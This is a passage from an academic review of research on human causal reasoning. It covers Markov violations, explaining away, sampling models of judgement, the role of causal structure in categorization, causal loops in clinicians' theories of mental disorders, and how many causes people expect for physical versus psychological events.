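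Ozdemir and Walker's first experiment gives a rough idea of how much a listener can infer from one named cause. Suppose speakers name the abnormal cause 78% of the time when the outcome needs both causes and 21% of the time when either is enough. A flatmate who hears anatomy named and knows that Suzy needed both passes, but not which subject was harder for her, should be 78% sure that it was anatomy. One who knows that anatomy was her weak subject, but not whether she needed one pass or both, should be about 79% sure that she needed both. A flatmate who knows neither fact can't infer either one. Anatomy is then about as likely to be her strong subject as her weak one, and the flatmate learns only that if it was her weak subject, she probably needed both passes.

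Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, argue that the effects of normality can arise from conversation itself. In their model, "because" means only that something was one of the causes, and speakers choose which cause to mention by considering how a listener will interpret it. This is an alternative to the idea that people privately rank causes by strength and then name the strongest. Their account fits less obviously with the rating experiments, where participants weren't explaining anything to anyone, although they may have read "Billy caused it" as a remark that someone might make.

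Their example also shows how naming a single cause can convey a whole pattern. A woman comes back from a work trip with a tan, and a friend asks why. The friend knows that she could have got it from being in Rome while it was sunny, from a tanning salon, or from both. Five combinations of being in Rome, sunny weather and the salon are consistent with the tan. The woman answers that she was in Rome. Rome was a cause of the tan in only two of the five combinations, and it was sunny in both, so her friend also learns that the sun was a cause and that it had to work together with her being in Rome. If the friend already knows that it rained in Rome all week, the same answer explains nothing.

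## Experiments on inference from a known causal pattern

To test how accurately people reason with a causal pattern, experimenters teach them a small causal graph, tell them the state of one or two variables and ask how probable another is.

### Do causes compete?

In 1992 the psychologists Michael Waldmann and Keith Holyoak published early evidence that people treat common causes and common effects differently. Their participants first learned that one feature predicted an outcome, then saw that feature only together with a second one. Some participants thought of the features as possible causes of the outcome, and others as its effects, like the symptoms of a disease.

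If the features are causes, the first one already accounts for the outcome, so there is no evidence that the second does anything. If they are effects, the first is no reason to doubt the second, because one disease can produce both symptoms. People's ratings followed this logic, discounting the second feature when it was a possible cause but much less when it was an effect. The features and outcomes appeared together equally often in both versions, so the difference is hard to explain if people merely associate one with the other.

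David Shanks and Francisco López disputed the finding in 1996, reporting experiments in which people discounted the second feature regardless of causal direction. Waldmann and Holyoak defended their conclusion the following year, and Waldmann later found the difference again in new experiments. Participants had to keep the causal direction in mind while learning from examples, and they may not always have done so, which was part of the difficulty. Later researchers made the causal graph much harder to overlook.

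### Errors with common causes and chains

*A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) describes a typical task. Students learn that low interest rates cause small trade deficits and high retirement savings, and read a short explanation of how each link works. They might then hear about an economy with low interest rates and normal savings, and mark the probability of a small trade deficit on a scale from 0 to 100%. Other students learn the same causal pattern with variables from meteorology or sociology, so that the results don't depend on one field.

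The correct answer doesn't depend on the savings, because the interest rate screens off the two effects from each other. But a student who is told only in words that X causes Y and Y causes Z may suspect that X also affects Z directly, and doesn't know how strong the links are.

Rottman and Hastie (2015), in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, addressed this by showing people the data. For each of three graphs, 51 students saw 32 imaginary people one at a time, with each of three bodily measurements either high or low. They then predicted one measurement from the others and earned eight cents for each correct answer. The table shows their average answers when they knew that the middle variable was high. (The middle variable is the common cause, or the second event in the chain.)

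| Other outer variable | Correct answer | Chain | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75% | 78% | 77% |
| Low | 75% | 59% | 65% |

The other outer variable should have made no difference, so these are Markov violations. Of the 51 students, 44 gave higher answers when the irrelevant variable was high, so the violations did not come from just a few careless students. For 19 of the 44, the difference was statistically significant on their own answers alone, compared with the one or two students expected by chance.

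Almost all the error came from cases where the two clues conflicted, and students had seen few of these. The middle variable was high in 16 of the 32 imaginary people, but the other outer variable was low in only four of those 16. The variable that students were asked to predict was high in three of the four.

Rottman and Hastie's longer 2016 article reported average violations of 19 and 13 percentage points in two studies. Rehder and Waldmann (2017) compared people who only read about a graph with people who also saw data generated by it. Those who only read the description made larger errors, so seeing data seems to reduce the error, though it doesn't remove it. The average violations in two of their conditions were 6 and 15 points.

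It isn't clear whether chains or common causes are harder. The violation in the table is larger for the chain, but when Rottman and Hastie repeated the study with 50 students and measurements from 0 to 100, they found a reliable violation for the common cause but not the chain. Since the two patterns imply the same independencies, the lack of a stable difference suggests that people aren't much better at one than the other.

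People may also assume too readily that if A makes B more likely and B makes C more likely in a causal chain, then A makes C more likely. The Markov condition guarantees this, but real data need not satisfy the condition. For example, among four people, one might have A, B and C, one only A and B, one only B and C, and one none of them. A is then positively correlated with B, and B with C, but half the people with A have C, and so do half the people without A. *Transitive reasoning distorts induction in causal chains* reports two experiments in which participants saw data of this kind, and their belief in the chain distorted their judgements of how A and C were related.

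### Errors with two causes of one effect

People often treat one cause of an effect as evidence for the other, even when the causes are independent and they don't yet know whether the effect occurred. This error is less consistent than the violations for common causes and chains. When Rottman and Hastie's students knew nothing about the effect, they put the probability of one cause at 52% if the other was high and 51% if it was low. The correct answer was 50% in both cases. But *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* (Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) used data with the same frequencies and found that people treated the causes as related. Rottman and Hastie found the same in their study with measurements from 0 to 100.

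People have more trouble with explaining away. In Rottman and Hastie's first study, either of two causes could produce the effect, and the effect never occurred without at least one of them. The table shows how probable students thought one cause was when they knew the effect had occurred.

| Other cause | Correct answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 60% | 70% |
| Unknown | 71% | 59% |
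| Absent | 100% | 69% |

When students learned that the other cause was present, they should have lowered their estimate, but on average they raised it. When they learned that the other cause was absent, the remaining cause was certain, but they put its probability at only 69%.

Students did better with the 0 to 100 measurements, perhaps because it is easier to see how two quantities trade off. For example, if a child's IQ were exactly the average of its parents', a child with an IQ of 100 whose mother's was 120 would need a father with 80. In the study, each extra point on one cause should have lowered the estimate of the other by 0.8 points when the effect stayed the same. The median student lowered it by 0.44, and only five of the 50 lowered it by more than 0.8.

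Some apparent failures may occur because the correct change is too small to notice. In *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) asked 37 people about islands where three kinds of mosquito transmit an invented disease, Ling fever. Each month, an islander has a 70% chance of being bitten by an infected mosquito of each kind. Reb bites transmit the fever 90% of the time and Mar bites 50% of the time. Participants knew that an islander had the fever. They then learned whether one kind of mosquito had bitten that islander, and said whether this made a bite from another kind more probable, less probable or neither.

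For a patient with the fever, the probability of a Reb bite is about 85%. It rises to 97% if no Mar mosquito bit the patient, but drops only to 81% if one did, because bites are so common that the patient may well have had both. Across the experiment, the correct rise averaged 16 points and the correct drop 4. Participants were right about two thirds of the time when the probability should have risen. When it should have dropped, they were right only 35% of the time, and 57% of the time they said it did not change.

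This can't be the whole explanation, because students in Rottman and Hastie's study raised their estimates by only 10 points when the correct rise was 29. People may also imagine that the causes work together. When a patient didn't have Ling fever, learning of a Mar bite should have left the probability of a Reb bite unchanged, and half of the answers were correct. But in 42% of them, students judged the Reb bite less probable. That would be correct if the bites reinforced each other, just as fuel without a fire suggests there was no spark.

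### A reasoner who takes too few samples

Zachary Davis and Bob Rehder proposed in 2020 that a single process produces most of these errors. In their model, the mutation sampler, people imagine possible states of the whole system and base their answer on how often each comes up. With unlimited time this method would give correct answers. People go wrong because they stop early and tend to start from the same states.

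The steps are as follows.

1. The reasoner glances at the graph and picks a starting state that fits all the arrows. If every cause makes its effect more likely, that means everything is present or everything is absent.
2. They imagine one variable changing. If the new state is at least as probable as the current one, they move to it. If it is less probable, they move only some of the time, so they accept a state a third as probable on a third of occasions. If they don't move, they count the current state again.
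3. They repeat this a limited number of times.
4. They look at the states that match the question and work out how often the variable they want was present. If no state matches, they answer 50%.

Rottman and Hastie's common-cause data show how this distorts the probabilities. All three variables were high in nine of the 32 cases and low in another nine, so 56% of an accurate sample would be in one of these two states. If a reasoner starts in one of them and takes 12 samples, counting the first, an average of 62% of the samples will be in these states. With four samples, the average is 74%.

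Suppose the reasoner knows that the cause and one effect are high. The correct probability that the other effect is high is 75%, but the estimate pooled over many runs is 79% for runs of 12 samples and 87% for runs of four. If the known effect is low instead, many short runs won't include a matching state, so the reasoner will often fall back on 50%. The reasoner's answer therefore depends on the known effect even though the cause is known, which is a Markov violation.

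The same starting states account for the errors people make with common effects. A reasoner who too often imagines both causes present will think the causes are related. They will also keep believing in one cause after learning that the other is present, which weakens explaining away.

One alternative to the starting-state explanation is that information "leaks" past a variable that should block it, so that savings still affect a judgement about the trade deficit even when the interest rate is known. Rehder (2016) tested formal versions of both explanations in *Beyond Markov*, and the data fitted better with a preference for states in which everything is present or everything is absent.

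### Making the error disappear

The model predicts that the violation will change direction when a common cause promotes one effect and inhibits the other (makes it less likely). The states that fit these causal links are the two in which the promoted effect matches the cause and the inhibited effect is the opposite, rather than those in which all three are present or all three are absent. People should therefore think one effect is less likely when the other is present. Rehder reports that he had found this in an earlier study.

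His 2025 experiment used a graph with the same diamond shape as Pacer and Lombrozo's disease graph, with one cause at the top, two middle variables and a final effect. For 56 students, all four links made their effects more likely. For another 56, one of the two links into the final effect was inhibitory. For example, they read that high retirement savings prevent high job mobility, because workers with a secure future don't look for better-paid jobs. In this second version, the top cause makes the final effect more likely by one route and less likely by the other, so no combination of values agrees with all four links. The model therefore has no favoured starting state and predicts no violation.

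Students then judged one middle variable from the top cause and the other middle variable. The average violation was 9.6 points when all the links were generative (made their effects more likely) and 2.5 points when one was inhibitory. The 2.5-point violation was not reliably different from zero.

This result is striking because the inhibitory link didn't affect the correct answer. With or without that link, the top cause screens off the two middle variables from each other, provided the final effect is unknown. But the experiment doesn't prove that the students were sampling. After allowing for the sampling model's extra parameter, ordinary probability theory fitted their answers in the inhibitory conditions slightly better than the sampling model did.

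The leaking account might also explain the result. With one inhibitory link, information leaking through the final effect would lower judgements while information leaking through the top cause raised them, and the two might roughly cancel. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by making the links into the final effect much weaker. If the leaks were cancelling, the violation should reappear. The mutation sampler's starting states don't depend on the strength of the links, so it predicts that the violation would still be absent.

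### Deadlines and repeated questions

If people make Markov violations because they take too few samples, they should make larger ones when they have less time. Kolvoort and colleagues gave participants 6, 9 or 20 seconds to answer each question about a common cause, a chain or a common effect. Answers were off by 14.5 points on average with the shortest deadline and 12.6 with the longest, but Markov violations and failures to explain away stayed about the same size. A second, online experiment had the same result.

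Time pressure mainly pulled answers towards 50%, and people who gave these cautious answers also reported less confidence in them. Kolvoort and colleagues conclude that caution and Markov violations have different sources. If so, one sampling process can't produce both, at least in its present form. A very quick habit of assuming that things go together could produce the violations, because people would still have time for it under a six-second deadline.

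The researchers excluded 15 of the 41 participants in the first experiment and 20 of the 37 in the second because their average error was above 18 points, which is what someone would get by answering 50% every time. The remaining participants were therefore fairly good reasoners, but they still made the standard errors.

Another prediction does better, namely that people who answer the same question twice should give different answers, because two short runs of samples will usually differ. *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* (Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues, 2024) tested this by disguising the repetition, using equivalent questions about five topics that sometimes asked about a variable's presence and sometimes about its absence. Each person answered each of six kinds of question 20 times. Two answers by the same person to the same kind of question differed by about 11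 to 14 points on average, and the size of this difference varied with the kind of question. Many answers were exactly 50%, especially when the two clues conflicted.

Careless clicking alone should have produced about the same variation on every question. Rehder reports that the mutation sampler explained the variation better than careless responses or misread questions. The evidence from repeated questions therefore supports the sampler, although the evidence from deadlines counts against it. A version in which people take roughly the same number of samples however long they have might fit both, but its supporters would need another explanation for why accuracy falls under time pressure.

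### Hidden mechanisms

Markov violations are errors only if participants accept the graph as drawn, and they may have a more complex one in mind. Suppose a cause produces each of two effects 80% of the time and nothing else produces them. If the cause is present but the first effect is missing, something may have stopped the cause from working normally, and it might have blocked the second effect too. Psychologists call this a shared disabler.

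Even a very rare shared disabler can justify a typical Markov violation. If the disabler is present in one case in 40 and each effect still occurs 80% of the time overall, the probability of the second effect is 82% when the first is present and 72% when it is absent. That ten-point gap is about the size of the violation Rehder found with generative links, and nobody could rule out such a rare condition after seeing 32 cases.

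Juhwa Park and Steven Sloman tested this idea in 2013 by varying whether a cause produced its effects through the same mechanism or different ones. For instance, smoking might harm the lungs and the blood vessels in similar ways, but it costs the smoker money in a different way. People violated screening off more often when the mechanisms were the same. In one experiment, some judgements differed by about 20 points and others by almost nothing.

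Mayrhofer and Waldmann (2015) described aliens who shared thoughts, and varied which aliens seemed to be doing the causing. In one version, a single alien sent its thoughts to the others, so a failure to send would affect all of them. In another, the others read that alien's mind, so each failure was more likely to be the individual reader's fault. The causal graph was the same, but people made larger Markov violations when the sender was active.

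The mutation sampler doesn't predict these differences, because its starting states depend only on which variables are linked and whether the links are generative or inhibitory. But shared disablers don't easily explain Rehder's result with the diamond. He changed a link into the final effect and left the two links from the top cause to the middle variables as they were. A disabler shared by those two links would have been just as plausible as before, yet the violation almost vanished. Shared disablers also don't explain why people treat two causes of one effect as related before they know anything about the effect. That would require people to suspect something that influences both causes.

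The hidden-mechanism account can more easily explain the results with deadlines, since people who already believe in a shared disabler needn't change that belief when hurried. A more direct test would cross the two manipulations, using the diamond with either similar or different mechanisms for the top links and with or without an inhibitory link below. If only mechanisms matter, the inhibitory link should have no effect. If only starting states matter, similar mechanisms shouldn't increase the error. It seems quite possible that both matter, since there is evidence for each account that the other can't easily explain.

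### When chains seem stronger than common causes

In the experiments above, researchers usually told people the state of the middle variable. Bes, Sloman and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian Inference*, did not. They told French students about three variables, such as magnesium level, sleep quality and muscle tone. All three were high in 40% of people and low in another 40%, and the other 20% had a mix. The students then read a causal explanation of these figures and judged, for example, how likely Mary was to have good muscle tone, given that she slept well.

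Each version gave the same figures, and only the explanation varied. In a predictive chain, sleep led to muscle tone. In a diagnostic chain, muscle tone led to sleep, so students had to reason from effect to cause. In the common-cause version, magnesium improved both. A control version gave no explanation. The second and third experiments added direct chains, in which nothing came between the two variables in the question.

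| Experiment | People | Order of probability judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 144 | Predictive chain highest, then diagnostic chain and control, common cause lowest |
| 1 | 58 of them | Common cause lowest, no clear difference between the two chains |
| 1 | 57 of them | No clear difference among the three patterns, control lowest |
| 1 | 29 of them | Predictive chain highest, diagnostic chain lowest |
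| 2 | All 180 | Predictive above diagnostic, direct above indirect, chains above common cause |
| 2 | 36% of them | Predictive above diagnostic |
| 2 | 64% of them | No clear difference between directions, common cause above chains |
| 3 | All 120 | Predictive above diagnostic, direct above indirect, chains above common cause |
| 3 | 39% of them | Predictive above diagnostic |
| 3 | 61% of them | No clear difference between directions |

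On average, people drew stronger conclusions along a chain than between two effects of a common cause. But the larger group in the second experiment reportedly did the opposite, so average results are a poor guide to how any one person reasons with these patterns.

Bes and colleagues suggest that people judge a probability by how easily they can explain the event. With a chain, they can reason in one direction, from the evidence to the event, but with a common cause they have to reason back from sleep to magnesium and then forward to muscle tone. The statistics seem to have mattered little. In the third experiment, judgements didn't differ reliably between students who saw 60 individual cases and those who saw only five. Most judgements were also far too low. The probability calculated from the figures was about 87%, but the students' averages were around 50 to 60%.

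One weakness of the design is that the figures don't quite fit any of the graphs. If the mixed cases are evenly divided, as they were in the long series, then among people with high magnesium, 92% of good sleepers have good muscle tone but only 50% of poor sleepers do, although magnesium should have screened off the other two variables from each other. A careful student could therefore have doubted the explanation. But this problem was the same for every pattern, so it doesn't explain why the common cause came out lowest.

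Probability theory doesn't either, as long as each link is generative and equally strong in every pattern. Bes and colleagues prove that the common-cause answer must then lie between the predictive and diagnostic answers, or equal them. In the earlier medical examples, the answer was 0.66 for a predictive chain (from knee injury to broken sleep) and 0.57 for a common cause (the thyroid). If one patient in five has the knee injury, reasoning back from broken sleep to the injury gives 0.49. Only the 29 students in the smallest group of the first experiment gave answers in that order, and even for them the difference between the common cause and the diagnostic chain was not quite statistically significant.

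## Experiments on categories held together by causes

In most of the experiments so far, people reasoned about particular events, such as an alien's symptoms or a fire. People also have causal beliefs about whole kinds of things. These beliefs are a good place to look for homeostasis, because Keil thought it fundamental to explanations of natural kinds.

Psychological essentialism is the theory that people believe each natural kind has a hidden inner nature, or essence, that causes its members' familiar features. The theory is about people's beliefs, so it could be right even if species have no essences. On a causal graph, the essence is a common cause. Ahn and Kim (2008), in *Causal Theories of Mental Disorder Concepts*, give the example of a plant that looks exactly like a tulip but lacks tulip DNA, which they think nobody would accept as a true tulip.

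Alternatively, people may think of a kind much as Boyd did, as a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. If the properties sustain one another, no single property is essential, and a plant with all the other properties of a tulip should count as a tulip or something close to one. The two views also lead to different expectations about change. Suppose that birds on an island lose the ability to fly. Someone who thinks light bones and flight sustain each other will expect later generations to have heavier bones, but someone who thinks an inner nature produces each feature separately has no reason to expect the bones to change.

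But on either view, people should expect the features of a kind to occur together, so we can't infer which view they hold from that expectation. Researchers have mostly used invented categories, because they can then decide which features cause which.

### Why causes count for more

People know that birds fly and nest in trees, but also that they nest in trees because they can fly, as Kim and Rehder point out in *Causal Status, Coherence, and Essentialized Categories*. The psychologist Woo-kyoung Ahn proposed that this causal knowledge determines how much each feature matters. According to the causal status hypothesis, which Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2000) tested in *Causal status as a determinant of feature centrality*, people treat a cause as more important to category membership than its effect.

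In the first experiment, people learned about an invented category with three features that formed a causal chain. They judged whether things that lacked one of the features still belonged to the category. They were most reluctant to accept something without the first cause and least reluctant when only the final effect was missing.

Ahn and Dennis, in *Dissociation Between Categorization And Similarity Judgment*, found that people weighted causes and effects differently when classifying things than when judging how similar they were. The extra weight given to causes therefore depends on the task, and doesn't come simply from causes attracting more attention in general.

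Sloman, Love and Ahn (1997), in *Feature Centrality and Conceptual Coherence*, offered a more general account. They argued that a robin that doesn't eat is harder to imagine than one that doesn't chirp because more of a robin's other features depend on eating. Rehder and Martin (2011), in *A Generative Model of Causal Cycles*, showed how this account scores the features in a three-feature chain. If each link has a strength of 2, each feature scores twice as much as the one that depends on it, so when the last feature scores 1, the middle one scores 2 and the first scores 4.

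The causal status effect is compatible with essentialism but only weak evidence for it. An essentialist would expect roughly this effect, because an essence causes the other features and nothing in the kind causes it. But under the scoring rule any feature, essence or not, scores highly if enough others depend on it, and the experiments used ordinary features that people could be told about directly.

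### Categories with one cause or one effect

Rehder ran an experiment comparing common-cause and common-effect categories built from everyday features. According to *Causal reasoning with mental models*, one feature caused the other three in a common-cause category, while three features caused the fourth in a common-effect category. Participants then rated how well things with different combinations of features fitted the category, and their ratings depended on which causal pattern they had learned.

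Rehder also tested essentialism with such categories in his dissertation, *The Essence of Categories* (1998). If common-cause categories seem natural because they resemble kinds with an essence, the shared cause should dominate classification. People should also learn these categories more easily and be more willing to assume that a new property found in one member belongs to the others. Only the prediction about classification held. That result wasn't specific to common causes, because people classified the same way when most of the features produced a single shared effect.

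The causal status hypothesis can't easily explain the common-effect result, because the scoring rule would give each of the three causes a 2 and their shared effect only a 1. The learning result is a problem for anyone who thinks the common cause is the natural pattern for concepts, since "natural" can mean easy to learn. Ahn's conclusion partly agrees with Rehder's. She inferred from the kinds of categories people preferred to form that common-cause and common-effect structures are both more natural than the alternatives.

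### Which combinations make sense

Rehder (2001), in *Causal Categorization with Bayes Nets*, proposed that people classify something by how likely the category's causal graph is to have produced it. They would therefore consider combinations of features as well as individual ones. An ostrich is an unusual bird, but its features fit together because its wings are too small for flight and it doesn't fly. A bird that flew with such small wings would have more of the usual features, but they would fit together less well.

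A category with two features, a cause and its effect, shows where this account and the scoring rule differ. Suppose 70% of members have the cause, and other influences produce the effect 7% of the time. (Rehder and Martin found that these values best fitted the experiments described below.) The table shows how common each combination would be.

| Features present | Cause works 75% of the time | Cause always works |
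|---|---|---|
| Both | 54% | 70% |
| Neither | 28% | 28% |
| Cause only | 16% | 0% |
| Effect only | 2% | 2% |

In both columns, something with neither feature is a more probable member than something with only one. The scoring rule can't produce this result because it adds up the scores of the features present, so losing a feature always makes something a worse member.

The accounts also differ on how the strength of the causal link affects the importance of each feature. When the cause produces the effect 75% of the time, a member without the effect is more probable than one without the cause, so people should show the causal status effect. When the cause always produces the effect, a member with the cause but not the effect is impossible, so the effect becomes the more important feature. The scoring rule instead predicts that a stronger link makes the cause even more important.

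Rehder's account also explains why a shared effect can matter so much. If three independent causes each occur in 70% of members, and each produces the effect 75% of the time when present, about 90% of members will have the effect. Its absence is then more surprising than the absence of any one cause.

### Features that cause each other

Nancy Kim and three colleagues tested categories with causal loops in 2009. In the first of their six experiments, 48 students read about invented disorders with three symptoms each, such as "Symptom P". In one disorder, two symptoms caused each other. In the others, the symptoms formed a causal chain or a common-cause structure, or had no causal connection. The students judged whether a patient with every symptom except one had the disorder, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers subtracted each answer from 100, so a higher figure means the missing symptom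 mattered more.

If people follow a loop round indefinitely, the scoring rule makes its symptoms the most important of all, because each symptom's score has to be twice the other's and both scores keep growing. Kim and her colleagues suggested that people simplify this by unrolling the loop a single step. They consider only how symptom A at present affects symptom B later, and how B at present affects A later. Each symptom then has just one effect and scores 2.

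| Missing symptom | Score if the loop never ends | Score if the loop runs one step | How much it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of two others | 4 | 4 | 75 |
| First in a chain | 4 | 4 | 73 |
| Middle of a chain | 2 | 2 | 59 |
| Either one in the loop | No limit | 2 | 51 |
| Last in a chain | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| Effect of a common cause | 1 | 1 | 29 |

The symptoms in the loop mattered less than a common cause or the first link of a chain, and about as much as the middle of a chain (the difference between 51 and 59 was not reliable). This result fits the one-step version.

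The other five experiments, with 144 students in all, put a loop and an ordinary cause and effect in the same category. The features in the loop never mattered reliably more than the ordinary cause. In one experiment, the researchers spelled out that A would then cause B again, "and so on", but the averages were still 57 for the loop, 55 for the ordinary cause and 45 for its effect. The pattern was the same for animals and artefacts, and it held when the students saw no diagram.

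People didn't treat the features in a loop as the most central to the category, as might be expected if they thought mutual support was what makes something a kind. This doesn't show that they ignored the loop, and Rehder and Martin give a reason why the ratings are hard to interpret. When a patient has only one of the two symptoms in a loop, two causal links are broken, because that symptom is present without its cause and without its effect, whereas only one link is broken when a patient lacks just an ordinary cause. The low ratings for a patient with half a loop may partly reflect the extra broken link rather than the importance of the missing symptom.

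### Losing both features at once

Rehder and Martin separated the two explanations by removing features in pairs. They taught 96 students about an invented type of star, car or shrimp with four features. Two of the features caused each other, and a third caused the fourth. For example, a star's ionised helium might make it very hot. Half the students learned that each cause worked 75% of the time, and the other half learned that it always worked. The students then rated how sure they were that various items belonged to the category.

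| Item | Causes work 75% of the time | Causes always work |
|---|---|---|
| One feature missing | 34 | 21 |
| Both features of a linked pair missing | 69 | 67 |

People rated an item that lacked half its features much higher than one that lacked a single feature, provided that the missing features were causally linked. The strength of the links also affected ratings in the way Rehder's account predicts. With weaker links, items missing a cause were rated lower than items missing an effect (32 versus 37). With links that always worked, items missing an effect were rated lower.

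The scoring rule fitted these data poorly. Its predictions correlated 0.58 with the average ratings, and it fitted best when Rehder and Martin set the strength of every causal link to zero. Their own model had a correlation of 0.97, although it had fewer adjustable values.

Their model also unrolls the loop by one step. Suppose 400 shrimp start out in four groups of 100, with both features of the loop, only the first, only the second or neither. Features already present stay, and each produces the other 75% of the time if it is missing. Of the 200 shrimp that began with one feature, 150 gain the other. That leaves 250 with both, 50 with one and 100 with neither, so the features are now both present or both absent in 350 shrimp, up from 200.

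Someone who reasons this way expects the features to cluster, which is half of what homeostasis requires. But the students were equally ready to expect an ordinary cause and its effect to occur together. Rehder and Martin's experiments show that people understand which features should go together in a loop, but they don't show that people prefer loops to one-way causes.

One step may also be too few. If the loop runs again, only about 12 of the 400 shrimp will still have just one feature, and soon almost none will have one without the other, even though each link is unreliable. Rehder and Martin left open how many steps people consider. In four later experiments, Rehder found evidence against models that only unroll a loop over time. The results favoured chain graphs, which join the features of a loop with an undirected link and can describe how often they occur together once the system has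 settled.

If that is right, people may think of the features in a loop simply as going together, like the friends in Slater's clique, rather than as parts of a repeating process. They would then have a concept of a stable cluster, but not much of an explanation of why it is stable.

### Clinicians' theories of disorders

Experiments with invented shrimp can't show whether people's existing concepts contain causal loops. Mental disorders are a better test because clinicians know a great deal about them, and the standard American diagnostic manual, the DSM, mostly defines them by lists of symptoms, without a theory of their causes.

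Ahn and Kim describe their research (Kim and Ahn, 2002) in which practising clinical psychologists drew the relations among the symptoms of various disorders. The clinicians drew an average of 56.6 arrows per disorder, and 97% of the relations were causal or implied a cause. For familiar disorders such as depression, clinicians with different theoretical backgrounds agreed significantly with one another, and laypeople agreed with the general structure.

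These theories affected diagnosis. The DSM at the time required four symptoms for anorexia nervosa and gave them equal weight. Clinicians, however, rated a distorted body image as the most important for the diagnosis and missed periods as the least important. They thought that the first caused many of the other symptoms and the second caused very few. When the researchers described patients who met the same number of criteria, clinicians were more likely to diagnose those whose symptoms were causally central. About an hour later, they also remembered the central symptoms better and were more likely to recall central symptoms that the patients had never had.

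In *The influence of causal connections between symptoms on the diagnosis*, Flores, Cobos and colleagues looked for signs of this reasoning while people were reading reports. The reports listed the same symptoms in an order that either fitted or contradicted a causal chain. The order affected experienced clinicians' reading times but not students'. Information about order and causal connections influenced both groups' later judgements. Clinicians apparently use their causal theories very quickly, though this experiment tested chains and not loops.

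### Do people's own theories contain loops?

Many people include feedback loops when they draw their causal theories of a category. Rehder and Martin report that 65% of the drawings in Kim and Ahn's research included loops, and these were drawn by laypeople, who had no professional theory to defend. In another study by Kim, two thirds of the participants drew loops for natural kinds and artefacts. Loops were also frequent when 20 Dutch child therapists drew their theories of autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and two other childhood disorders. However, the therapists were asked what maintained each disorder and shown how to draw mutual effects, which made loops more likely.

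The number of arrows alone also makes some loops likely. A disorder with 12 symptoms would have 132 possible arrows between them, and someone who drew 56 of these at random would produce about 12 pairs of symptoms that caused each other. People don't draw arrows at random, and someone who insisted on tracing everything back to one root could avoid loops altogether. The loops therefore show that people don't insist on this, but a loop might just be two arrows that someone considered separately.

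Some evidence suggests that people judge causal structure piecemeal. *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems* reports that when people watched quantities that could influence one another over time, most judged one pair of variables at a time instead of whole structures. They often drew a direct link between two variables that were connected only through a third.

Deserno, Borsboom and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Highways to happiness for autistic adults*. They asked 29 clinicians questions such as how far depressed mood causes the cognitive problems associated with autism, and then how far those problems cause depressed mood. They averaged the answers and combined them into a single network. The clinicians judged one link at a time, and each rated only one of the network's three parts, so any loop in the network could have arisen without anyone thinking about it as a whole.

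A more direct comparison comes from psychiatry, where researchers disagree about whether a disorder is the common cause of its symptoms or a self-sustaining cluster of them. *Perceived Causal Networks* explains that, in the conventional view, depression causes poor sleep, loss of pleasure and feelings of worthlessness. According to the rival network theory, these symptoms can cause one another in a circle, which could keep a person depressed long after the event that started the depression.

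Schumacher and Kriston (2026), in *Mental Health Professionals' Attitudes Towards the Network Theory of Mental Disorders*, described both views to 257 professionals, most of whom had never heard of the network theory. The professionals rated statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

| Statement or group of statements | Average rating |
|---|---|
| What disorders are like, according to the network theory | 1.4 |
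| How disorders arise, according to the network theory | 0.7 |
| Most symptoms have the same underlying cause | −0.1 |
| Most symptoms don't strongly affect one another | −1.7 |
| Treatment should target the underlying cause | 1.5 |

The professionals readily accepted that symptoms affect one another, but when asked what a clinician should do, they still wanted to treat an underlying cause. These answers needn't conflict, because one cause could start a disorder that a loop then sustains, as in the thyroid patient's case. The survey explained the network theory before asking about it, and people who liked the idea may have been more willing to take part.

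Beliefs about mental disorders are an imperfect guide to beliefs about natural kinds. Ahn and Kim report that both clinicians and students were reluctant to regard the DSM's disorders as categories that exist in nature. A person could accept that the symptoms of depression cause one another in loops and still believe that something hidden makes an animal a tiger.

People can reason with a causal loop when someone tells them about it, and many also draw one when given a list of features to connect. They therefore seem to find it fairly natural to believe that two features cause each other. A homeostatic explanation adds that the features persist because of this mutual causation. Someone who draws arrows both ways between insomnia and worry has said that each causes the other, but not that this is why both persist. An experimenter could test for the additional belief by saying that the original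 cause of the insomnia has gone and asking whether the patient will now recover. People who think homeostatically should expect the trouble to continue, while people who believe only that each causes the other may expect it to fade.

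## What patterns people expect when none is given

The clinicians who drew their theories of mental disorders started with a list of symptoms to connect. More often, people know only that something has happened and have to guess how many causes it had and how they fit together. Strickland, Silver and Keil studied such guesses in eight experiments, comparing physical events with psychological ones.

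Researchers predicted that people would expect more causes for psychological events than for physical ones. Earlier research suggested that people think of human choices as free, with many influences and no fixed result, but see physical events as the predictable outcome of a few causes. By about age five, for example, children say that a person could have acted differently but that an object could not.

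### How many causes

In Experiment 1a, 18 adults read five sentences about physical events, such as "A house burns down", and five about psychological events, such as "A teacher becomes depressed". On a scale from 0 to 100, they estimated how many specific things had probably caused each event and how many would probably result from it. Later experiments changed the scale, the events or the task.

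| Experiment | People | Task | Causes: physical | Causes: psychological | Effects: physical | Effects: psychological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 18 | Estimate from 0 to 100 | 27.87 | 48.96 | 38.77 | 38.37 |
| 1b | 18 | Estimate from 0 to 10 | 3.71 | 4.79 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| 1d | 20 | Estimate from 0 to 100, new events | 20.47 | 32.33 | 34.89 | 26.44 |
| 2 | 33 | List up to 12 | 2.50 | 3.65 | 2.31 | 2.43 |
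| 5 | 192 | Estimate from 0 to 100, same conditions described in two ways | 31.89 | 39.80 | 47.77 | 48.16 |

Probably nobody in Experiment 1a had 49 causes of a teacher's depression in mind. Estimates were lower when the response scale was smaller, and people who had to write the causes down listed only two to four. The estimates are therefore best used to compare the two kinds of event.

The early samples were very small, and the difference in the number of causes was only just statistically significant in Experiments 1b and 1d. Experiment 1c, with 19 people, also found fewer causes for physical events, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the reported figures conflict. The main text gives an average of 12.94 causes for simple physical events such as a computer starting, while the figures listed for the individual events average about 29. Still, the difference was in the same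 direction every time, including in Experiment 1d. Ten people who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the sentences for that experiment, so the difference probably doesn't come from the researchers' choice of events.

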